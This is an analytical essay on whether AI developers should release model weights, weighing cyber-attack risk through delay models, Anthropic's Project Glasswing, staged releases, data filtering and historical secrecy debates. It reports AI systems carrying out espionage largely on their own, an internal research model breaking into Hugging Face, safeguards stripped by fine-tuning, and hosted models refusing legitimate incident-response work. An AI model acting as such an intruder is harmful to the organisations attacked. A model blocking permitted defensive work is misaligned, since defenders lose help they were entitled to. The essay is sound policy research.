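The most serious known attacks using AI have involved closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Another criminal, who seemed unable to write ransomware without Claude's help, was selling it for $400 to $1,200. That autumn Anthropic attributed a spying campaign against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state group. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely by itself. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also involved closed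 models, but no human attacker directed them.

These cases show that opportunists can get real help from closed models despite the safeguards. They don't show that attackers prefer closed models, because misuse of those models is easier to detect. Anthropic could describe the attacks because it can see what its customers do with Claude, but nobody can see what a criminal does with a model on their own machine. Investigators could identify the model behind LameHug partly because the software contacted Hugging Face's online service to use it. Closed models were also further ahead at hacking in 2025, which gave attackers a good reason to choose them. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro can match Mythos 5 on some tests, attackers have less reason to accept a company's monitoring.

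In October 2026 researchers disclosed an unusual number of critical software flaws. Lambert (2026), who campaigns for open models, described this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The disclosures are not evidence of harm from open weights, because researchers found the best-known flaws, in the programming language PHP, using OpenAI and Google models, and by late October nobody had reported mass attacks on them. The danger from open weights comes after a fix is published, when anyone who can run a model like GLM-5.3 can try to build an attack before everyone has updated.

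## When does withholding a model slow adversaries more than defenders?

A developer that keeps a capable model closed denies it to criminals and hostile states, but also to many of the people they attack. Small hospitals, local governments and volunteers who maintain free software could use it to find and fix their own security flaws. Whether withholding the model improves security depends largely on which attackers and defenders can find something equivalent elsewhere, and how soon.

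### Attackers, defenders and published research

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, and held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the weights in stages and, by Commey's count, finished 264 days after the announcement. Many researchers objected, often with arguments borrowed from computer security. They said that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders could not prepare for a tool they had never studied. Two master's students at Brown University built their own copy of GPT-2 and published it to show how easily an attacker could do the same.

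Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether such arguments hold for AI. They argue that the answer depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge even if it weren't published, and whether defenders can use it to develop a fix.

Publication most helps attackers who can apply an idea but could not have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a release. A new scientific insight mostly helps experts, who can write the code themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

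Defenders benefit from a publication if it tells them something new, an effective fix exists, someone has the resources to develop the fix, and it can be distributed at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers little protection. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

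Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse, like a flaw in a physical lock, was often hard to fix, because it exploits the ways people normally deal with each other. They cited criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Detecting fake voices might require someone to monitor ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would promote misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, not the scientific and economic benefits of openness.

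By 2026 models had become good at attacking software, which Shevlane and Dafoe considered relatively easy to repair, but defenders now have less time to repair it. In August 2026 the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy proposed a fix for a flaw in a web library he maintains, and within minutes he saw attempts to exploit it in his server logs. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) adds that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough description, so attackers could have been using it before he published the patch.

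### Putting delay into numbers

Commey modelled mathematically what attackers would get anyway if a developer withheld an AI model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminal groups, find a substitute at a yearly rate λS, and defenders without special access find one at a yearly rate λD. The average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's starting values are λS = 0.95, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and λD = 0.70, or about 1.43 years. Each rate is the sum of the rates for several routes. For example, an adversary with a rate of 0.30 for theft and 0.65 for foreign releases would have a total of 0.95.

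The discount rate, ρ, sets how much more early access is worth than late access. At ρ = 0.35, having the capability a year from now is worth about 70% as much as having it today.

If a group gets a substitute after T years and keeps it, the discounted value of its access from then on adds up to e^(−ρT)/ρ. Commey assumes that a group still searching has the same chance of success in every month. The average of e^(−ρT) over all possible waits is then λ/(λ + ρ), and dividing by ρ gives the group's expected discounted access, A:

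A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

For adversaries, A is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09. For defenders, it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. If the developer released the weights at once and everyone could use them immediately, both groups would have 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Withholding therefore takes away 0.77 from adversaries and 0.95 from defenders. Because A always rises with λ, defenders lose more access than adversaries whenever λS is greater than λD, whatever the discount rate.

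Withholding a model can also delay adversaries more than defenders. Commey gives an example with λS = 0.2 and λD = 1.5, so that adversaries wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders eight months. These rates could describe a capability that software maintainers can easily buy from another supplier, while foreign laboratories are years behind and theft is difficult. The chance that a group still has no substitute after one year is e^(−λ), which is 0.82 for the adversary and 0.22 for the defender. A release would reduce both chances to zero, so it would add those amounts to each group's expected capability, on a scale where 0 means certainly lacking the model and 1 means certainly having it.

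Withholding a model can slow adversaries more than defenders even when adversaries find substitutes faster, if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders. Releasing it adds 0.68 to the adversaries' capability after a year and 0.61 to the defenders'.

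Opportunistic attackers mostly lack substitutes, so the rate at which they find them is close to zero. Commey counts the harm they do separately, as a continuing effect of public access. Even if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding may be the better choice because it stops amateurs. If the main worry is a state that already has an equivalent model, withholding doesn't reduce that state's capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

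Commey counts a rival developer's release as a substitute, so every new open-weight model makes withholding the next one look less useful. Shevlane and Dafoe would object to this part of the reasoning. They argue that researchers should disregard the excuse that someone else will publish soon, and should ask what they would want the whole field to do. Each view makes sense for a different kind of decision-maker. One company can do little about λS, but a government that regulates many companies, or several companies acting together, might be able to lower it.

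### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give the model to chosen defenders first and release it to everyone later. In 2008 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu studied a similar problem in software security, namely how long to keep a flaw secret so that the manufacturer can fix it. A defender-first window works only if the chosen defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is:

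μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if both have unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders deploy slowly, with μ = 0.5, and adversaries find substitutes fast, with λS = 4. Defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. The first part is 0.5/4.5, or about 11%. With a one-year window, the second part is about 99%, so the chance is still about 11%. Withholding the model from the public forever would barely improve it, because adversaries usually find a substitute long before the year is over. Speeding up deployment would help much more. If defenders needed five months on average (μ = 2.5), the chance would rise to 38%.

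With Commey's starting values, μ = 2.5 and λS = 0.95, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. Part of the remaining risk comes from assuming that adversaries are as likely to succeed in the first month as in the twelfth, but they may have little chance until another laboratory catches up. If they always needed 1.05 years, the same window would succeed 92% of the time. So the formula may underestimate how often short windows succeed when theft is unlikely.

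### Which policy comes out best?

Commey compared four policies by overall welfare, which is the benefit of access minus the harm from attacks and from being unable to recall a release. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the rates at which each group finds substitutes and the amount of opportunistic misuse. Commey then repeated it with wider input ranges.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best | Share with wider ranges |
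|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 44% | 33% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | 31% | 24% |
| Controlled access only | 18% | 32% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 7% | 11% |

The table's 44% is the share of combinations in which releasing weights with safeguards is best, not the probability that developers should do so. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the policies compete and spread the combinations evenly across those ranges, but there is no evidence that every value in a range is equally likely. The shares also depend heavily on the ranges. With narrower ones, controlled access is best in only 8% of combinations. In nearly a fifth of the combinations where the defender-first policy is best, its lead is trivial, at less than 0.01 units of welfare compared with a typical margin of 0.23.

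Within the main set of combinations, controlled access is best in 25% of the quarter where adversaries are slowest to find substitutes, relative to defenders, and in 13% of the quarter where they are fastest. When the combinations are grouped by opportunistic misuse instead, controlled access is best in 2.5% of the lowest quarter and 38% of the highest. Under these assumptions, the number of amateurs who would misuse a model matters more than how fast a state could replace it. The assumed benefits of openness also matter at least as much as that speed. Controlled access is best in 31.5% of the quarter where those benefits are smallest and in 6.5% of the quarter where they are largest.

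### The restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried something close to a defender-first window in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 7 April, the company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models spread.

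Commey's defender-first policy ends with releasing the weights, but Anthropic planned to keep its weights closed. In the long term, it aimed to sell access to equally capable models once its safeguards were strong enough. Other developers could still end the defenders' head start by releasing a similar model.

Anthropic had expected competitors to take 6 to 18 months to catch up with Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Just over three weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in three. In AISI's later results, GPT-5.5 succeeded three times and a newer version of Mythos Preview six. OpenAI had nearly caught up, but it put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and offered a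 less restricted one only to vetted defenders, so attackers did not get an easy substitute.

A handful of members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to the later Claude Mythos 5. The restriction on Mythos Preview may therefore have delayed attackers by up to seven months if they could neither gain unauthorized access nor get around a hosted model's safeguards.

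Some defenders made better use of the time than others. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Companies that owned the affected code could fix it quickly, as Mozilla had done with Firefox, but volunteer projects were slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Each patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

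May was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but the backlog remained in November. On a dashboard updated on 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629 (12% of those reported). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94%, so most were probably real. Anthropic also warns that users may not have installed the patches.

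The security company VulnCheck thinks the programme has achieved little. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and finds that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The second number is hard to interpret, because attackers may have ignored the other flaws as unimportant or lost their chance when maintainers fixed them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and finds it only partly justified, because outsiders can see only the open-source work and the count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products.

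Commey's formula has a single deployment rate, so it cannot show that a window of restricted access worked for a browser maker and failed for a volunteer project. Too few defenders had access, too. Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in June, but its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. The restriction probably helped large software companies, which had both the model and the staff to act on its findings. Volunteer projects would probably have benefited more from extra help with patching than from a longer window.

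### When hosted models refused to help

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the defenders could not use leading hosted models to analyze the attack, even though they could pay for them. The intruder had entered through a malicious dataset, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems, leaving a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that investigators had to give a model large amounts of real attack code to make sense of the log, and the hosted models' safeguards blocked it.

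Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours rather than the usual days, and Hugging Face did not send the attack data or the credentials outside the company to do it. It advises other organisations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

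In Commey's terms, a model that refuses the task is inadequate, even if the defender has a paid account. Hugging Face found a substitute quickly because Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 the month before and Hugging Face had the chips and engineers to run it. A small hospital would probably have lacked both the chips and the engineers. Defenders can also lose hosted access altogether, as Fable 5's users did after the American export directive of June 2026.

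The incident is weaker evidence on whether developers should release their most capable models. According to OpenAI's August investigation, which Commey summarises, the main intruder was an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had never released the model, and nothing suggests that publishing its weights would have prevented the break-in. Nobody ran a controlled comparison of GLM-5.2 with a hosted model, or reported how long it would have taken to get an exemption from the providers.

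### What nobody has measured

All of Commey's inputs are illustrative. A developer that wanted to apply the analysis to a real release would need six things that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route (λS);
- how long different kinds of defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them (λD);
- how long it takes to get from having a model to having working protection (μ);
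- how many attackers could act only because of a public release, and how much harm they would do;
- how much protection wider participation adds, and whether it is cheaper to turn a capability into an attack or a defence;
- how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender.

AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber skills compares release dates, so it doesn't measure λS or λD. A state might steal a model much sooner, while a hospital might wait years for machines that can run an open one. No measurement can settle the discount rate, because it expresses how much more someone cares about the near future than about later years.

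Separate estimates of λS and λD would not be enough. Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but both may get one on the same day, when a company like Moonshot publishes new weights. The outcome then depends on who can put the model to use faster. AI companies could start by measuring how often they refuse legitimate security work, since they have records of the requests and can ask the customers. It would be much harder to count the attackers who could act only because of a public release, although opportunistic misuse is one of the inputs that most affect the choice of policy in Commey's comparison.

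## Can partial restrictions keep the benefits of openness?

Developers have several options between publishing a model in full and keeping it secret. They can give defenders a head start, release the model in stages, remove dangerous material from its training data, forbid certain uses, or share it only with people they have vetted. They can also publish a model but not the research behind it.

### Releasing a model in stages

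GPT-2 is the best-known staged release. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about the model, along with the weights of a version with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November. Anyone could study the method and experiment with a weaker model from the first day, but the public had to wait almost nine months for the strongest one.

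OpenAI used the time between releases to gather evidence, partly by giving four academic groups early access. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version, so most of the improvement was public by August. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone. OpenAI released the full model anyway because it had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions.

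This doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm, especially since the Brown students' copy of the full model was already public by August. OpenAI may also have focused on the wrong danger. In 2019 it worried mainly about fake news, but in 2022 it reported that real misuse of its next model, GPT-3, included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI could see this because GPT-3 ran on its own service. A developer that releases downloadable weights in stages learns much less about how people use each version.

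In August 2026 Z.ai tried a much shorter delay, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Meanwhile, it let selected security partners test the model. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary limit with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use their best hacking models and have set no end date for the requirement.

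Z.ai announced that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw, so the two-week delay gave defenders very little time. It may have helped the security partners, but it probably did not give volunteers enough time.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American developer Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages, with each stage depending on evidence instead of a fixed schedule. The company would first give monitored access to a limited group, then open its service to the public, and publish the weights only if testing and the state of society's defences justified it. It admits that it has not settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

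### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can also filter the most dangerous material out of the training data and then publish the model's weights. Everyone can still download and adapt the model. Users can still remove its refusals, but there is much less dangerous knowledge for them to recover.

In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford tested data filtering by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without texts about biological threats. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such texts, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026)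 point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it also removed many harmless documents. A separate experiment at Anthropic reduced a model's advantage over random guessing on dangerous questions by a third.

Filtering does not always work. Casper and colleagues report that it had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, perhaps because of how OpenAI carried it out. A filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper, and many models can now search for these themselves. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker's main difficulty might be collecting the right texts.

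Hacking skill is harder to filter out of a model than biological knowledge. Thinking Machines suggests that much biological knowledge rests on particular experimental findings, which a model must read because it cannot easily work them out. Attacking software relies more on general programming skill. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at hacking during training although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced the skill to security material in its general data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary programming tasks. However, K3.1 Pro was built on Kimi K3, so this filtering began only after the model's initial training.

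Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Moonshot gave the model the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and allowed it three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
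| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

K3.1 Pro would have improved on K3 by 57 percentage points with the security material, and it still improved by 48 points without it, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain. These are Moonshot's own figures, but AISI also found that the released model was about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores for K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash that suggest another problem. V4.1-Flash is also an open-weight model, so an attacker could download it instead.

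Moonshot said it aimed only to keep an open release from extending the limits of AI hacking, and it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need capable open models, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. Filtering makes the model less useful to those defenders as well as to attackers.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

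A licence limits what people may legally do with a model but doesn't change the model. Honest users therefore keep nearly all the benefits of an open release, and people who ignore the terms get the same benefits.

To enforce a ban on military use, a developer has to learn of the breach, identify the user and find a court with power over them. Meta could do little about the Chinese military researchers who built ChatBIT on Llama. American defence contractors had more reason to fear a lawsuit, so until Meta exempted them in November 2024, its ban probably restrained them more than it restrained the Chinese military.

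The terms that limit a model's use also tend to disappear as people adapt it. Tse and colleagues note that modified copies on sharing sites do not reliably keep them. The sites could remove copies that break the rules, but enforcement looks weak. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards.

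Licences work better against large companies. GLM-5.3's licence requires the very largest companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before they use the model commercially, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Some uses are exempt, such as products that use the model only within particular features, and the licence allows everyone else to do almost anything. A big cloud provider would struggle to evade the review, and Z.ai could use the review to demand checks on the provider's customers.

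### Access for vetted researchers

A developer can also give weights only to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. These researchers can retrain the model and study its internal activity, which they cannot normally do through a hosted service. This approach keeps much of the scientific value of openness but little of the economic value, because a start-up cannot build a business on a model that it may use only for research.

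Özcan and colleagues compare sharing weights with selected recipients to the way medical databases such as UK Biobank vet applicants before sharing sensitive data. But a single careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public permanently. This appears to be how the first Llama leaked. OpenAI's partners did not leak GPT-2, but there were only four partner groups.

Letting researchers work on the developer's own computers is safer than letting them download the weights. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service on which customers fine-tune models with their own data while the company keeps the weights. The company can watch for misuse and close accounts. Fine-tuning still gives customers more power to weaken a model's safeguards than ordinary chat does, so the risk is between that of a chatbot and that of a download. Thinking Machines, which would profit from wider use of hosted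 fine-tuning, recommends it as one stage on the way to open weights.

Researchers who depend on a hosted model can also lose it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about 100 papers had used. Nobody outside the company could then have repeated those experiments. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers, but it had no obligation to.

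### Release tiers based on tests

Özcan and colleagues propose choosing between these options based on how dangerous tests show a model to be. Most models would remain fully open. Models above a danger threshold would go only to verified researchers or stay on controlled computers, and some might never be safe to share. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

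The more detailed November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, divides models into three zones. A developer may release a green model in full. A yellow model needs extra safeguards and a restricted or staged release, and the developer must delay releasing a red model. To choose a zone, the developer considers where people would use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do and how well society could cope. An unchanged model could therefore move from red to yellow if enough people fixed the flaws it could exploit.

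The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models. Suppose a model refuses every request for help with making a virus, but gives useful help once someone has fine-tuned it. The developer might reasonably offer it as a monitored service, because customers would be using the version that refuses. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to judge the model by the help it gives after fine-tuning.

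Neither proposal sets a pass mark. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Commercial pressure could also influence that judgement. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example of a staged release, but one of the framework's two authors is the company that made the model.

Tiers also do little if other developers ignore them and publish equally dangerous models. Few open-weight developers report the necessary tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. They found mentions of removing unsafe data for six families, a description of harmful fine-tuning tests for only one, gpt-oss, and no mention of staged release for any. Some developers may have taken precautions without writing about them.

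### Unsolved technical problems

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reviews the available safeguards and concludes that none can guarantee safety. It rates two as especially important: filtering training data and running a full-access audit before release. In the audit, testers get the weights and try to make the model as dangerous as they can.

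Casper and colleagues, who include several of the institute's researchers, list 16 open problems in five areas:

| Area | Purpose | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keep a model from learning dangerous skills | Models may work out dangerous knowledge from harmless texts, and filters must cope with many languages |
| Tamper-resistant training | Stop users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards | Attackers can undo current methods quickly and cheaply |
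| Tampering tests | Find out what a model could do after an attacker alters it | There are too many possible alterations to test them all |
| Staged deployment | Let people use a model without holding all of it | Users may reconstruct the missing part, and splitting a model slows it down |
| Tracing models | Identify where a modified copy came from | Fine-tuning, compressing or merging models can erase identifying marks |

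Tamper-resistant training would make the biggest difference to open weights, because a developer could publish a model and trust its safeguards to last. Inventors of such methods often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but when other teams attack them, the best methods last only several hundred steps.

Encryption might one day let people run a model without being able to read or alter its weights. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

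### Withheld papers

Laboratories can also restrict what they publish about their methods. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the sources of its training data and the computing power used. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change.

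At Google DeepMind, commercial motives also seem to have mattered most. In April 2025 current and former researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company had made papers harder to publish and was holding back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. They said it was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models.

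Leading laboratories still publish plenty of research. DeepMind alone presented more than 100 papers at one conference in December 2024. Openness has declined mostly in what companies disclose about their main products. On Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures this disclosure, companies averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Stanford changed some questions and added companies between the two editions, so the real decline may be smaller. Companies disclosed particularly little about training data and computing power.

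Secrecy can slow competitors, but not necessarily for long. DeepSeek's R1 came only about four months after OpenAI's o1.

Outside researchers lose the chance to find mistakes like those DeepMind's team found in OpenAI's formulas for model size. They also cannot tell whether a model scored well on a test because its training data included the answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one of its motives. Academics studying how models reason can do more with open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1.

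Secrecy also holds back research on making open models safer. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering harmful material from training data, but the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that the details of their methods and results were not public. Casper and colleagues add that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why filtering worked in one model and failed in another. A developer has a good security reason to keep its list of removed documents private, since it would lead attackers to dangerous material. But the developer could publish how much it removed and how far the model's dangerous skills fell, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro's hacking scores, without helping attackers much.

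## How did governments weigh scientific openness before large AI models?

Governments and scientists argued about whether to publish dangerous research long before AI laboratories began withholding papers. Disputes over nuclear fission, Soviet spying, encryption and bird flu shaped several of the American rules that now apply to AI research. One of these disputes produced a clear test for when the benefits of secrecy outweigh its harms.

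### Silence about nuclear fission

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might power a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would build one first, and in early 1939 he asked colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published evidence of the extra neutrons that spring. Within days of the group's April paper, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible nuclear explosive.

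A second attempt, in the summer of 1940, worked better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the editors of American journals to send him papers on uranium, and a committee of scientists decided which ones to withhold. The journals published the withheld papers after the war with their original submission dates, so authors did not lose credit.

The silence may have misled Germany. Enrico Fermi found in 1940 that very pure graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor, and reluctantly kept the result to himself. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite was unsuitable, so the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since at least one German scientist had noticed the problem of impurities. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy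 Flerov, who saw in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

### The Corson panel

By 1980 American officials were mainly worried about the Soviet Union. The CIA's list of what Soviet agencies had obtained from the West included missile guidance systems and complete processes for making microchips. A senior Commerce Department official compared Soviet intelligence to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". In August 1982, a few days before an engineering conference opened in San Diego, the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn. The Pentagon later seemed likely to clear many of them.

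That March, the National Academy of Sciences and the Defense Department had agreed to set up a panel on the problem under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Its 19 members included university presidents, technology executives, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and a former under secretary of defence. They all received secret intelligence briefings. Their instructions included artificial intelligence among the fields they might examine.

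*Scientific Communication and National Security*, the National Academies panel's 1982 report, accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology and that some of this had damaged American security. But the intelligence agencies had shown the panel no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused such damage. The serious losses came from equipment sales, spying, illegal exports and resale through other countries. Soviet weapons designers were also cautious about new science, and the secrecy of their own system made it hard for them to learn what Soviet researchers had read.

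The panel worried more about tacit knowledge, or "know-how", such as the long "recipe" of exact steps for making a microchip. A Soviet visitor who spent months on a microelectronics project therefore posed more danger than a published paper about the project.

The panel also thought that secrecy would slow American work. Restrictions would drive good researchers and students out of the affected fields, let mistakes go unnoticed, and keep engineers from hearing about useful results. Its main example was the free spread of information about the transistor in the early 1950s, which had given the American electronics industry a huge boost. But according to a historical appendix by the National Academies, when the United States published much of its wartime radar research after the Second World War, it greatly helped industry at home and also helped the Soviet Union.

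The panel answered that even if both countries read the same papers, American companies and military laboratories would turn them into products sooner and keep the United States ahead. It called this strategy "security by accomplishment", in contrast to security through secrecy. The panel doubted that secrecy would last anyway, because the United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of technology and other countries would eventually make the same discoveries. Every government had learned from the first use of the atomic bomb that such a weapon was possible, which may have been the most valuable fact about it.

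The assumption about speed is the weakest part of this argument. In a footnote, the panel conceded that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often and might therefore adopt some technologies sooner, and that it had not been able to investigate this. It also admitted that the lack of documented losses did not prove that none had occurred. The university presidents had an obvious interest in fewer restrictions, but the conclusions were unanimous, so the former defence and intelligence officials supported them too.

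The panel recommended leaving university research free of restrictions unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. It is advancing fast, and little time passes between a discovery and its use.
2. It has clear, direct military uses, or it is dual-use and the research involves production techniques.
3. Obtaining it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

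Research on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins useful in medicine, was moving fast but offered no military advantage. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses, but the field was mature and unlikely to bring the Soviet Union any sudden benefit. The case for limiting openness was clearest in parts of microelectronics.

The panel thought officials should consider classifying government-funded research that would soon lead to a military product. For other research that met all four criteria, it proposed milder contract terms. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from a project and have 60 days to request changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish.

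Corson wanted "high walls around narrow areas", but he explained in *What price security?* that the government's list of militarily critical technologies was a secret 700-page document. In principle, exporters could face heavy fines under rules based on a list they were not allowed to read. According to *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls*, a second academy panel found in 1987 that export controls still served neither military security nor the economy well.

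### NSDD-189 and the published-information exemption

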